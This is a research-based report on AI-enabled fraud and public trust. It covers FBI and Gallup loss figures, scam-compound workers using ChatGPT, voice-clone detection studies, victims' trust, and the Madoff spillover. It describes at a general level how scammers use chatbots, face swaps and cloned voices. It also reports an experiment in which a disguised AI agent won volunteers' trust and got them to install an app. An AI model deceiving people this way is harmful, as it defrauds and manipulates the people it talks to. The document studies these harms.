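The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the kind of crime, because investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI. The average loss was about $145,000 in investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI and $118,000 in all investment fraud complaints. The remaining gap may exist because AI makes these scams more effective, or because wealthier operations use more AI.

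Reported losses were already growing quickly before generative AI became widely available. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. They took another three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. Even if none of the $893 million in AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase between 2024 and 2025.

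The FBI thinks its count of AI-related crime is too low. It argues that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, citing the gap between the $632 million of AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion of all investment losses. The gap alone does not show this, because it would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI. But there is good reason to expect an undercount, because victims cannot tell whether a language model wrote a fluent message or whether a voice is a good clone. People aged 60 or over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones, perhaps because they are less likely to suspect AI.

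The count could also be too high in some categories. Victims who have read about voice cloning may assume a convincing impostor used it, when the caller was only a good actor. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI in a complaint even if the criminals used none. The FBI counts complaints that report AI-related information, which is a broader category than complaints with evidence that AI was used in the deception.

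Gallup asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% of respondents from affected households said it had. This is more than five times the AI-related share of complaints to the FBI. The 12% comes from 472 people, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Neither figure is based on an examination of the messages or recordings.

### What scam workers say about AI

People who have worked inside scam operations can describe the tools used there better than victims can. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with insiders from the guarded compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run romance-baiting scams. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day.

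The insiders described a routine done by hand, in which a worker pastes the victim's messages into a chatbot, asks for a reply and copies it back. Workers also use the chatbot to make a rough draft sound as if a wealthy professional wrote it, and to translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. Some use face-swapping software in short video calls meant to prove the persona is real. Fewer than 35% of interviewees described experiments that went further, such as having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once.

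None of the insiders reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers cost less than automated access to a language model. The syndicates also keep the last stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, for their most experienced staff. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with strangers or built their trust, mostly by following scripts. A language model could most easily take over those jobs, and the researchers expect syndicates to automate them as models get cheaper and police raids make compounds riskier.

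The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 accounts cannot show how common AI is among scammers in general. They are relevant to the FBI's largest category, though, because the FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to Southeast Asian organisations that rely on forced labour. If those organisations use chatbots as routinely as the insiders described, far more investment fraud involved AI than victims reported.

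But AI's use in a scam does not mean that AI caused the loss. The compounds had scripts, training and thousands of workers before they had chatbots, and many of the same victims would probably have lost their money anyway. A chatbot lets each worker hold more conversations and reach victims whose language the worker does not speak. That should mean more attempts in more countries, and according to the erosion view, repeated attempts spread distrust. Gallup found that two in five Americans receive a scam attempt every day, but it could not tell how many of those attempts AI helped produce.

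### Fraud by people who do not exist

Synthetic identity fraud hardly appears in these figures. In the United States, a criminal might attach a real Social Security number, often that of a child with no credit history, to an invented name and date of birth. The first loan application usually fails, but it can lead a credit bureau to open a file on the invented person. The criminal then borrows and repays small sums for months until lenders offer larger ones, takes as much as possible and disappears. In a simpler version, the criminal claims unemployment or welfare payments in the invented name.

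The direct victim of fraud that uses an invented identity is usually the lender or benefits agency that paid out, and it may record the loss as an ordinary bad loan. If the criminal used a child's Social Security number, the child may find out only years later. Gallup's definition of a scam excludes these cases because no individual was tricked into handing over money. The FBI recorded 460 AI-related complaints of identity theft, with losses of $1.6 million, but an invented person cannot file a complaint, and lenders do not report every bad loan as a crime.

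AI helps scammers by making evidence that the invented person exists. According to the FBI, scammers now use AI to make identification documents and fake social media profiles, among other things (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). They can also use generated photographs and video when a bank asks a new customer to show their face. Employers face a similar problem when job applicants use false voices in online interviews. The FBI says these applicants seem to want access to a company's computer networks more than its money.

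The public mostly encounters this crime through the checks meant to stop it. A bank asks for a face scan, or a benefits office asks for another document and holds back a payment while it investigates. People with short financial records, such as young adults and recent immigrants, can find these checks hardest to pass because their records look much like those of an invented person. Many will never learn that fraud was the reason for the check. If they trust the agency less afterwards, the reason is how it treated them, which is closer to what the response view predicts.

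### Whether people can recognise a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) mainly tested whether listeners could tell a clone from the person it copied. They cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using recordings of two short prompts per person. They recruited 604 listeners online and split them between two tasks.

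In one task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two genuine clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

If we again assume that half of all calls are fake, these results imply that a call that sounds right has about a 90% chance of being genuine when the impostor is a person with a similar voice, and about a 55% chance when the impostor uses a clone. These figures are close to the 91% and 53% in the made-up example of the sheriff's calls.

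The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a long phone call would give a listener more speech to judge.

Del Mastro's call was closer to the identity task, since a frightened parent wants to know who is speaking and has little reason to wonder whether a machine made the voice. A mother should be harder to fool than the listeners, who did not know any of the speakers, because she knows her daughter's voice well. But she hears it over a phone line, distorted by crying, while a stranger threatens her child.

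*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI voices can sound more real than human ones, as some AI-generated faces look more real than photographs. In two experiments with 50 listeners each, they did not, though clones made from about four minutes of speech could sound as real as human voices. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, and some of the AI voices as more trustworthy, which could help a scammer who poses as an official. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the human speakers sound less human than they would on a call.

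Results were much worse when the clips came from scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (*Can You Tell It's AI?*, 2026) wrote the openings of four scam calls, about a bank, a tax bill, a lottery and a prize. One human speaker and one AI voice delivered each script both calmly and urgently, with the same "ums" and pauses in every version. Twenty-two listeners judged the 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, and five of the eight human clips for AI. They were often fairly confident in their wrong answers.

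The experiment used so few clips, and only two human speakers, that much may depend on how those two sounded. Someone reading out scripted hesitations can sound artificial. The AI voices were also ready-made commercial ones that did not copy anybody, so the experiment tested only whether people can recognise a machine, not an impostor. It still helps explain why complaints are a poor measure of AI in fraud. If people mistake real callers for machines this often, some of the victims who told Gallup or the FBI that AI had deceived them were probably wrong.

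### What a detection rate of 55% means

Writers on deepfakes often say that people detect them with about 55% accuracy. The figure comes from *As good as chance*, a review that combined 67 results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants, into an average of 55.54%. Guessing would give about 50% if half the clips were fake. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.87% to 62.10%, and because it includes 50%, the result is consistent with people on average only guessing.

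Scores differed widely by medium, with people averaging 62% on audio, 57% on video, 53% on images and 52% on text. The audio figure is the most relevant to cloned voices, but it is based on only eight results, and its interval runs from 38% to 83%. For faces alone, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found an average of 56.1% across 36 studies, which is close to the overall average and which they judged only slightly better than chance.

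The pooled rate does not measure how likely a person is to fall for a scam. Participants in these studies usually know that some of the clips are fake, and their only task is to judge them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises research in which prior warning affected the results. The target of a scam has had no warning but has other clues, such as a demand for a wire transfer to Mexico, and can hang up and call the real person.

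People can also improve with help. In *As good as chance*, participants who received training, AI support or similar help were right about 65% of the time. However, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech without making them better at identifying it. Advice such as "call back on a number you know" should hold up better as clones improve, because it does not depend on hearing the difference.

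### Whether an AI can run the scam better

A convincing voice is only one part of a scam. Criminals ran "grandparent" scams for years without AI, using an accomplice who sobbed into the phone. Bhatti and colleagues note from earlier research that people often go along with scam calls even after voicing suspicions. To know how much AI adds, researchers have to compare it with a human attempting the same deception.

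*Love, Lies, and Language Models* compared an AI agent with a person at the stage of romance baiting in which the scammer builds trust. Volunteers chatted with two partners on WhatsApp every day for a week and were told that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent that made typing errors, delayed its replies and went offline at night. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platforms that scammers promote.

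Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (about ten people) installed the app at the AI's request and 18% (about four) at the human's. The volunteers rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener".

That is a large difference for a small study, and the comparison favoured the AI in some ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, without the months of practice or the threats that drive workers in a compound. They recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app. The volunteers came from one university's community and its contacts. Still, the agent ran on two models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The result makes it plausible that an AI could replace most of a compound's staff without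 losing victims. It does not show that AI-run scams already take more money, because the volunteers risked nothing by installing a free app.

### Doubt about genuine voices

Even if AI added no fraud victims, it could damage trust by making people doubt real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, looked for this effect using an online game in which players judge whether a voice clip is real or fake. They compared 1,768 new players with 472 who had played an earlier version in 2021. Players recognised a similar share of the fakes in both years, 72.9% in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026, but the share of real clips they correctly identified fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

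Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown suspicious of genuine speech, and that this may be a greater danger than the deception itself. This is the most direct support for the erosion view among the findings on voices, but it is less clear than it first appears. If half the clips in a set are fake, those rates mean that players called about 50% of all clips fake in 2021 and about 54% in 2026. Suspicion rose, but by less than the drop of almost nine points suggests. The rest of the drop occurred because players had become worse at telling real from fake, probably because the fakes had improved. Players recognised only 61.3% of the newest commercial voices as fake.

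The 2026 test also drew its real clips from three collections, two of which came out after the 2021 study, so some of the clips may have been harder to recognise as real. The players in both years chose to take part, and people who seek out a game about deepfakes may be more alert to them than most. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and supplied some of those in the test.

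Other experiments give mixed results on whether people now lean towards suspicion. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, listeners judged most of the human scam callers to be machines. Barrington and colleagues' listeners were more accurate with real voices than with clones, and Stockner and colleagues found the same pattern with faces, so people in those studies tended to believe what they heard or saw. Müller and Choong's game may also overstate how readily people act on their doubts, because players lost nothing by calling a real voice fake. Someone who hangs up on their real bank may miss a warning about their account.

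## What being defrauded does to victims' trust and behaviour

Researchers who study fraud victims can measure how people change after a real loss, which listening tests and online games cannot show. They have measured three kinds of change. Victims may trust other people less, trust particular institutions less, such as their bank or the police, or act differently, for example by giving up online banking. Writers on fraud often fail to distinguish these changes, but any of them can happen without the others.

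The researchers studied fraud in general and did not separate out cases that involved AI, so applying their findings to cloned voices is an inference.

### Trust in other people

The strongest study of fraud specifically comes from China. *Trust No More?* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used answers given between 2012 and 2020 to the China Family Panel Studies, a nationally representative survey that returns to the same families every two years. For up to two years after a fraud, victims had lower generalised trust than other people with similar backgrounds, but their trust then tended to recover. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of how fraud affects its victims. *Trust No More?*, with 21,803 participants, is the only one it lists as longitudinal.

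A survey that interviews people once can only compare victims with everyone else at that moment, so it can make a difference that existed before the fraud look like an effect of it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that victims score 5.0 on a ten-point scale of trust and other people score 6.0. If a panel survey had interviewed the same victims a year before the fraud and they had scored 5.2, the fraud could account for only 0.2 of the one-point gap. The other 0.8 would have existed beforehand.

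Xia and colleagues controlled for demographic and economic differences between victims and other people, but people of the same age, income and education can still differ in lasting ways, such as temperament. If victims were simply less trusting people, however, the gap in trust should have persisted, and it closed. A temporary hardship could still produce the same pattern. Someone who loses a job may become more cynical for a while and also more tempted by a fake investment.

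The figure of two years is approximate. One victim might lose money a month before an interview and another a month after it, so the second would not answer the question about trust until the next interview, 23 months after the fraud. An average across such people would look much the same whether trust fell sharply and returned within six months or fell slightly and stayed down for two years. Xia and colleagues ask for more frequent interviews for this reason.

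*Victimization and Its Consequences for Well-Being* (Janssen, Oberwittler and Koeber, 2020) studied crime in general, comparing victims' trust before and after the crime. The researchers sent questionnaires to residents of 140 neighbourhoods in Cologne and Essen in spring 2014 and again 18 months later, and analysed 2,928 people who answered both. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 whether most people can be trusted, and listed the crimes they had suffered. The analysis also accounted for other misfortunes in the same period, including financial loss, serious illness and the death of a partner.

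Much of the gap in trust between victims and other people existed before the crime. Victims lost some trust in others, but far less than a one-time survey would have suggested, and most of the harm faded within 18 months. Violent crimes did more damage than property crimes. The researchers counted scams and dishonest sales as property crimes, along with burglary, theft and vandalism, so the category includes both minor thefts and the loss of a pension.

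*When does criminal victimization undermine generalized trust?* (2024) added a second group of 2,932 people, surveyed in the same way in 2020 and 2021. The researchers weighted the non-victims to resemble the victims and adjusted for how trusting each person was at the start. They expected serious or repeated crimes to do more harm, but found only weak evidence that they did. Violent crimes and some kinds of repeated victimisation had larger effects in the first group but not in the second. Janssen and colleagues report that Bauer (2015), in *Negative Experiences and Trust*, also found no substantial effect of crime on generalised trust.

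Fraud may be worse for trust than these averages suggest. Xia and colleagues studied it separately because a scammer, unlike a burglar, needs the victim's trust. Still, the Chinese and German panels both suggest that the loss of trust fades. Bai and colleagues instead describe "lasting trust erosion" among fraud victims, but most of the studies behind that conclusion interviewed people only once, so they cannot show that a change lasted.

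Victims themselves describe a larger effect. For the Home Office's *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime* (2025), the research company Ipsos telephoned 2,450 people in England and Wales in early 2019. All had reported a crime to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, between July 2017 and May 2018, and 48% said the crime had affected their trust in other people a great deal or a fair amount. Answers differed between victims of fraud and victims of cybercrime, such as hacking or a computer virus.

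| Affected "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | Fraud victims | Cybercrime victims |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 49% | 37% |
| Sense of safety online | 43% | 63% |
| Willingness to do things online | 28% | 39% |

The pattern makes sense, since a fraud victim has usually dealt with a liar, while someone whose account is hacked may never speak to the hacker. A call in a cloned voice resembles both crimes, so its victims might lose trust in both people and technology.

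The 48% is hard to compare with the panel results because Ipsos had no measurement from before the crime and no comparison group, and asked victims to judge how much the crime had changed them. People may not remember how trusting they used to be, and asking about the effects of a crime encourages them to find some. The interviews also took place 9 to 22 months after victims reported the crime, a period that falls mostly within the two years in which Xia and colleagues found lower trust.

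Even the high British figure implies a limited effect on a whole country if trust recovers. Gallup put each year's American victims at 6% of adults. If half of them lost trust and regained it after two years, about 6% of adults would be affected at any time, assuming that each year's victims were different people. The effect on national surveys would be smaller, because some victims already distrusted strangers and others would still say that most people can be trusted.

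### Trust in banks and the police

All the panel studies measured trust in people in general. None tracked victims' trust in the police, banks or government, so the evidence on those institutions comes from surveys and interviews that reached victims only after the fraud.

The most detailed is British. Abbasova and Subramanian (2026), in *The Impact of Fraud on Financial Inclusion in the UK*, surveyed 2,513 adults with household incomes below £40,000 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. The polling company Survation recruited them online in October 2025, with quotas for age, sex, region and education, and added 223 extra people who said they had been fraud victims. The researchers sorted 562 victims who had lost money into four groups:

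- 54% still had normal access to accounts and credit, but had lost trust in financial services or used more cash.
- 24% had lost trust or used more cash, and also had trouble keeping an account or getting a new one.
- 3% had trouble with accounts or credit but reported no loss of trust.
- 19% reported neither problem.

One survey question measured how far the fraud had affected trust in "financial institutions or online services", and another combined stress, anxiety and loss of confidence. A victim who still trusted the bank but had become wary of online shops could therefore count as having lost trust in financial services. The survey mainly covered the previous 12 months, so it could not show whether trust returns later, as the Chinese panel suggests.

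Banks' behaviour after the fraud may explain part of the loss of trust. Among victims who had trouble with accounts or credit, 89% had lost trust or turned to cash, compared with 72% of the others. Sixty-seven victims said their account had been permanently closed after the fraud. Abbasova and Subramanian speculate that banks may have suspected some of them of moving money for criminals, perhaps unknowingly. A person who loses savings to a scammer and then loses the account has good reason to distrust the bank. The response view would predict the gap between the two groups, but the survey cannot separate the effect of the bank's conduct from that of the fraud. Victims with the largest losses may have been more likely both to have trouble with accounts or credit and to lose trust.

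Victims whose bank had refunded them in full reported reduced trust about as often as those who got nothing back, although the UK payments regulator's survey found the opposite. Abbasova and Subramanian suggest that repayment may not have helped because a household with little money may miss rent or bills while it waits for a refund. Among low-income victims who lost money, 43% said the fraud had seriously affected their ability to pay essential bills.

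Most of the evidence on the police comes from interviews. The Police Foundation's *Behind the screen* describes a study by the consultancy Crest Advisory, in partnership with the foundation and Birkbeck, University of London. The researchers interviewed victims of bank, identity and romance fraud individually and held focus groups with members of the public. *Emotional toll on fraud victims worse than financial impact, research shows* (Jacques, 2024) reports more than 90 participants in total. Victims described the emotional harm as worse than the financial harm, even when they had lost tens of thousands of pounds.

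According to a summary by the criminal justice writer Russell Webster, participants thought few people reported online fraud because they doubted that the police could investigate it effectively, and because many had never heard of Action Fraud. The first reason reflects low confidence in the police's competence, which is one half of institutional trust. But the interviews cannot show that being defrauded caused this low confidence, because participants may have thought the same before and were explaining why people in general do not report.

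Victims who reported the fraud seem more willing to deal with the authorities again. In the Home Office survey, 80% said they would go to Action Fraud a second time, and a quarter of those who would not cited a previous bad experience. Onora O'Neill prefers to judge trust by what people do rather than what they tell pollsters, and a stated intention to report again is closer to conduct. However, people who expected nothing from the police had probably never contacted Action Fraud, so Ipsos could not have interviewed them for the survey.

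In these studies, researchers did not ask victims about regulators, including whether they trusted the financial regulator less. Banks and the police are more natural subjects for such questions, because the bank holds the victim's money and the police take the report. AI offices are even more remote from victims than the financial regulator.

### What victims do differently

Changes in behaviour are easier to observe than changes in trust, but one can change without the other. In the RUSI survey, almost everyone who had turned to cash had also lost trust, while about four in five of those who had lost trust had not turned to cash. By O'Neill's standard, these people's complaints would be weak evidence of distrust, since they kept using the services they said they distrusted. But poorer customers have few alternatives when bank branches and cash machines are closing, so their continued use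 of these services is also weak evidence of trust.

*Psychological Distress and Interventions for Older Victims of Crime*, a review, covers interview studies in which older fraud victims became more sceptical and some avoided online banking. Such caution can be sensible, but Abbasova and Subramanian worry that victims who move to cash or informal lenders lose the legal protections of banks and so face a greater risk of being defrauded again.

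Credit records offer a check that does not depend on victims' memory or willingness to answer questions. *Financial Consequences of Severe Identity Theft in the U.S.*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper by Blascak, Cheney and colleagues, examines what happened to the credit files of identity theft victims. The immediate damage was typically small and short-lived. Afterwards, victims' credit scores rose and stayed higher, and they had fewer overdue debts on record. A significant proportion moved from subprime scores, which lenders treat as risky, to prime ones.

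The theft may have made victims watch their accounts more closely, or correcting the file may have also removed older errors. Either way, a person can become more suspicious and financially better organised after a fraud. The improvement shows that suspicion need not drive victims out of the financial system, at least in the United States and after identity theft, where the criminal usually deceives a lender and not the person whose name is on the account. The study did not measure trust, so the improvement doesn't show that trust had returned.

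The Home Office found that 62% of fraud victims helped by a specialist care unit felt more aware of fraud and had discussed the risks with friends or family. These conversations might protect listeners, but they can also spread a victim's distrust to people whom no scammer has approached.

### Self-blame and anger

The kind of trust victims lose depends partly on whom they blame. In the Home Office survey, 56% of fraud victims felt embarrassed, ashamed or to blame, compared with 45% of cybercrime victims. The share was 46% among victims of advance-fee fraud, in which people pay in the hope of a larger reward or, in a dating scam, to help a supposed partner. It was 77% in a mixed group that included victims of investment, pension and charity fraud. This group had only 84 members, but its average loss of £45,599 was by far the largest, and four in five had received no refund.

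Investment fraud also accounts for most of the AI-related losses that Americans report to the FBI. If those victims feel as the British ones did, the victims of the costliest AI fraud are especially likely to blame themselves, and so less likely to blame an institution.

Not all fraud victims blame themselves. The review of older crime victims includes a study of victims of the Robert Maxwell scandal, in which the British publisher took hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds. They had trusted their pension provider, and had not answered a stranger's call or approved a suspicious payment. They were angry and did not blame themselves. Their case suggests that institutions lose more trust when victims think they did nothing wrong.

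AI could lead victims to blame themselves less and others more. One person told Home Office researchers, "if I can fall for it… there must be lots of people". A mother deceived by a clone of her daughter's voice could say the same with more conviction, because few people would expect her to have known better. She might then direct her anger at the scammer, the bank or the company behind the software. This is conjecture, because researchers have yet to compare how victims of voice cloning and other fraud victims assign blame.

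### Who becomes a victim, and who takes part in research

If trusting people lose money to fraud more often than others, a single survey will understate how much fraud damages trust. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, a Chinese study, found in its regressions that people with a stronger tendency to trust were more likely to have been victims of online fraud, as were impulsive people. Because the survey measured trust after the fraud, these victims had either remained as trusting as before or had started out even more trusting. But *Risk factors for fraud victimization*, which used a representative Dutch survey, found no clear personality profile of victims beyond low self-control.

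American data suggest the opposite. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), a study for the foundation of FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, surveyed 3,087 adults online in October 2023. The researchers had expected people who think the world is just to be more vulnerable, because they might trust others more easily, but found no such link. Instead, people who strongly believed the world to be unfair reported more scams. In the previous year, 25% of them had lost money, compared with 16% to 18% of other respondents. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other demographic differences, the figures were 21% and 14%.

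DeLiema and colleagues suggest that rigid, all-or-nothing beliefs lead people to overlook warning signs. Being scammed could just as plausibly lead to those beliefs, since it gives people good reason to think the world unfair, and the researchers acknowledge that the experience may have changed people's views. Only interviews from before the scam could show which came first. In the German panel, victims of crime in general had already scored worse before the crime, so surveys overstated the harm. Fraud could differ because a scammer, unlike a mugger, depends on the victim's cooperation.

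How researchers find victims matters as much. In DeLiema and colleagues' opt-in online sample, 19% had lost money in a year, about three times the share in Gallup's randomly recruited panel. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because DeLiema and colleagues asked about eight types of scam one by one, which helps people remember. But fraud surveys can also attract people with something to say about fraud. In the RUSI survey, 57% of victims had faced earlier fraud attempts, while official statistics put repeat victimisation at 11%. Abbasova and Subramanian think their survey may have drawn people more willing to share such experiences.

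Volunteers may therefore be the worst hit, which would exaggerate the effect of fraud on trust. The interview studies are most prone to this problem. Cross and her colleagues, for instance, chose Australians who had each lost at least A$10,000. The Home Office sample looks more typical, since half its members had lost £100 or less. The RUSI sample, however, left out households with incomes of £40,000 or more. Abbasova and Subramanian cite research by the Social Market Foundation, another think tank, which found that people at both ends of the income range suffered more payment fraud than those in the middle. Wealthier victims might react differently, as they can more easily absorb a loss or move to another bank.

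Research can also miss people who suffered badly. Among the victims RUSI studied who had received no refund, 43% had not reported the fraud, many of them out of shame or guilt, so a sample drawn from Action Fraud's records would miss them. Panel studies lose people too. Only 57% of those who answered the first German questionnaire answered the second, and those in the final analysis had been slightly more trusting at the start than the original sample. Janssen and colleagues think this made their estimates too low. Fraud could make the problem worse, because victims who no longer answer calls or letters from strangers are unlikely to answer a researcher's.

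## Whether fraud lowers trust among people who were not defrauded

About 6% of American adults lose money to a scam each year, and the Chinese and German panel studies suggest that victims regain most of their lost trust within about two years. To change how a whole country regards its institutions, fraud would therefore have to lower trust among people who lost nothing. These people might know a victim, receive scam messages that do not fool them, or see a convincing fake online. Economists have strong evidence about people who lived near the victims of one enormous fraud. The evidence on scam messages is weaker, and the experiments on fakes measure something slightly different from fraud.

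### What the Madoff fraud did to bystanders

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which his investment firm paid existing clients with money from new ones. The fraud came to light in December 2008. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, studied what other people living near the victims then did with their own savings.

"Trust Busting: The Effect of Fraud on Investor Behavior" identified Madoff's victims from a list that a US bankruptcy court released in February 2009. Without duplicates, the list had 10,276 names at 5,907 addresses, concentrated in the Northeast, southeast Florida and parts of California. The study then followed 3,951 other investment advisers from 2006 to 2010. It left out any firm suspected of having invested with Madoff, to measure the loss of trust among people he had not defrauded, separately from the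 loss of money.

Madoff's fraud emerged during a financial crisis, when investors everywhere were moving money to safer places, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown little about the fraud's effect. Gurun and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If, to use invented numbers, the assets of advisers near Madoff's victims grew by 12% and those of advisers elsewhere grew by 19%, the crisis could not explain the seven-point gap unless it hit the first group harder, since both groups lived through it. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in step without the fraud, and Gurun and colleagues found that they had done so before December 2008.

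Afterwards, advisers whose offices were near victims managed about 6.7% less money than comparable advisers elsewhere. The number of client accounts, which investment returns do not directly change, also fell by 4% to 7% more at these firms. Advisers whose clients were more exposed to the fraud were over 40% more likely to go out of business.

Gurun and colleagues estimated that the Madoff scandal caused clients to withdraw about $363 billion from their investment advisers. They based this on the number of victims in the states where each adviser's clients lived. Other versions of the calculation gave $318 billion to $430 billion. The victims' own losses, for which the court ordered $17 billion in restitution, could explain less than 5% of the withdrawals, so most of the money must have belonged to people whom Madoff had not defrauded.

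The $363 billion is a model estimate that could be too low or too high. National news coverage probably alarmed people in the comparison areas too, which would make the estimate too low, as the researchers point out. But the model weights all advisers equally when estimating the effect, then applies the result to every adviser's assets. A few very large firms hold much of the money, so the total would be too high if their clients reacted less than those of a typical small firm.

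Some of the withdrawn money went into banks. Deposits grew about 4% more in ZIP codes with at least one victim than in comparable ones. That difference accounts for roughly $97 billion, or 27%, of the withdrawals. Deposits rose abnormally by more than 5% in the victims' own ZIP codes and by almost 3% within ten miles, with no effect farther away.

The researchers conclude that the alarm spread mainly through people who knew each other, because local media would have spread it farther. Madoff had found many of his clients through Jewish communities and charities, and it fits this explanation that money left advisers mainly in states with both many victims and large Jewish populations. The media may still have played a part, because people in states with more victims searched for Madoff's name more often on Google.

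The results held when the researchers matched exposed areas with unexposed ones of similar wealth, age and religious composition. They did this because Madoff chose older, wealthier clients, who might have reacted more cautiously to the crisis anyway. They also ran the same analysis on other years, including the period after the technology bubble burst in 2000. If residents of the exposed areas always moved to safer investments in a downturn, they should have withdrawn money from their advisers then too, but they did not.

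### Whether the loss was one of trust

Gurun and colleagues found no sign up to four years later that exposed advisers were regaining the money they had lost, whereas the panel studies found that victims' trust in other people tended to recover. This is a serious problem for the view that fraud has only small and temporary effects on bystanders. However, savings can stay in a bank long after their owner has stopped worrying, because many people never get round to moving them back.

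The researchers also allow that investors may have raised their estimate of the chance of theft. Investors would withdraw their savings under either explanation, so the difference hardly matters to an economist. For public trust, the important question is which institutions people thought less of, and the withdrawals suggest that investors were selective. They moved money from advisers to banks, which are also regulated and whose deposits the government insures. Advisers who helped clients with financial planning, and so knew them better, lost almost no client money because of the scandal, while those who ran private funds like Madoff's lost the most.

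The public body most at fault was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Madoff's firm. An outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, had given it evidence of the fraud three times, beginning in 2000, but it acted only after Madoff's son reported his father. In a statement to the court, one victim wrote that the government had "failed us completely".

In Gallup surveys, confidence in the criminal justice system fell more among people who were more exposed to the fraud, but only among those with a college education or a higher income. This pattern is plausible because these groups were the most likely to have an investment adviser. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on withdrawals, however, because dividing a sample into several groups makes it more likely that one of them will show an effect by chance. The survey question was about criminal justice in general, so it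 does not show how people's opinion of the SEC changed, and the SEC's position is closer to that of an AI regulator.

### One famous fraudster and many anonymous ones

Madoff was a registered adviser, so his crime was evidence about advisers and the regulator that had approved them. When a scammer impersonates a bank, people who hear about the call learn that callers can lie about who they are, but they have less reason to conclude that banks steal. Such frauds may still reflect badly on the bank if it ignored warnings or refused a refund.

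The nearest parallel to Madoff in AI-enabled fraud would be a well-known institution whose own failure cost its customers money, such as a bank whose staff followed instructions from a cloned voice. Gurun and colleagues also cite Giannetti and Wang, who found that after federal action against a fraudulent company, households in its home state were less likely to own shares. That extends the finding beyond Madoff, but only to other named companies.

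Most scams are also much smaller than Madoff's. According to Quartz (2026), about a million people reported imposter scams to the FTC in 2025. Roughly four in five lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. Many victims are ashamed and tell few people, whereas a court published the names of Madoff's clients and everyone heard about his arrest at once. Someone who has already deleted dozens of fake toll notices may learn little from the next one.

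Ordinary scams may, however, affect more people who were not defrauded than Madoff's fraud did. Madoff's victims lived in only about 7% of ZIP codes, while victims of ordinary scams live almost everywhere. Gallup also found that, besides the victims themselves, 4% of adults live with someone who lost money to a scam in the past year. If victims alarm people within ten miles of them, nearly every American could already be affected.

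Difference-in-differences would then help little because it needs places that the fraud did not reach. Researchers could compare areas with more and fewer victims, but the differences would be smaller and hard to separate from differences in income and education. Small scams could therefore be lowering trust widely without the best available method detecting it. The Madoff study makes such spillover plausible but cannot show how large it is.

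### Criminals who pose as officials

Impersonation of officials is the kind of fraud most likely to affect trust in public authorities, because criminals use the authorities' own names. Complaints to the FBI have risen quickly. The table uses the annual figures in the FBI report for 2025. The last row gives the figures in the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which covers January 2025 to July 2026, minus the 2025 figures.

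| Period | Complaints of government impersonation | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,190 | $394 million |
| 2024 | 17,367 | $406 million |
| 2025 | 32,424 | $798 million |
| January to July 2026 | About 28,500 | About $800 million |

If the two documents count the same crimes, complaints came in about 50% faster in the first seven months of 2026 than in 2025, and losses in those seven months matched losses for all of 2025.

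The FTC's figures show a slower rise than the FBI's. Reported losses to government impersonators grew by about 17%, from $789 million in 2024 to $920 million in 2025 (FTC, 2026). According to an FTC alert reprinted by the Hays Post (2026), reports of these scams rose by 40%, partly because of fake messages about unpaid tolls. Complaints to the FBI grew by 87% over the same period. Both agencies recorded a real increase, but because their counts differ this much, some of the growth may come from changes in where victims report the crime.

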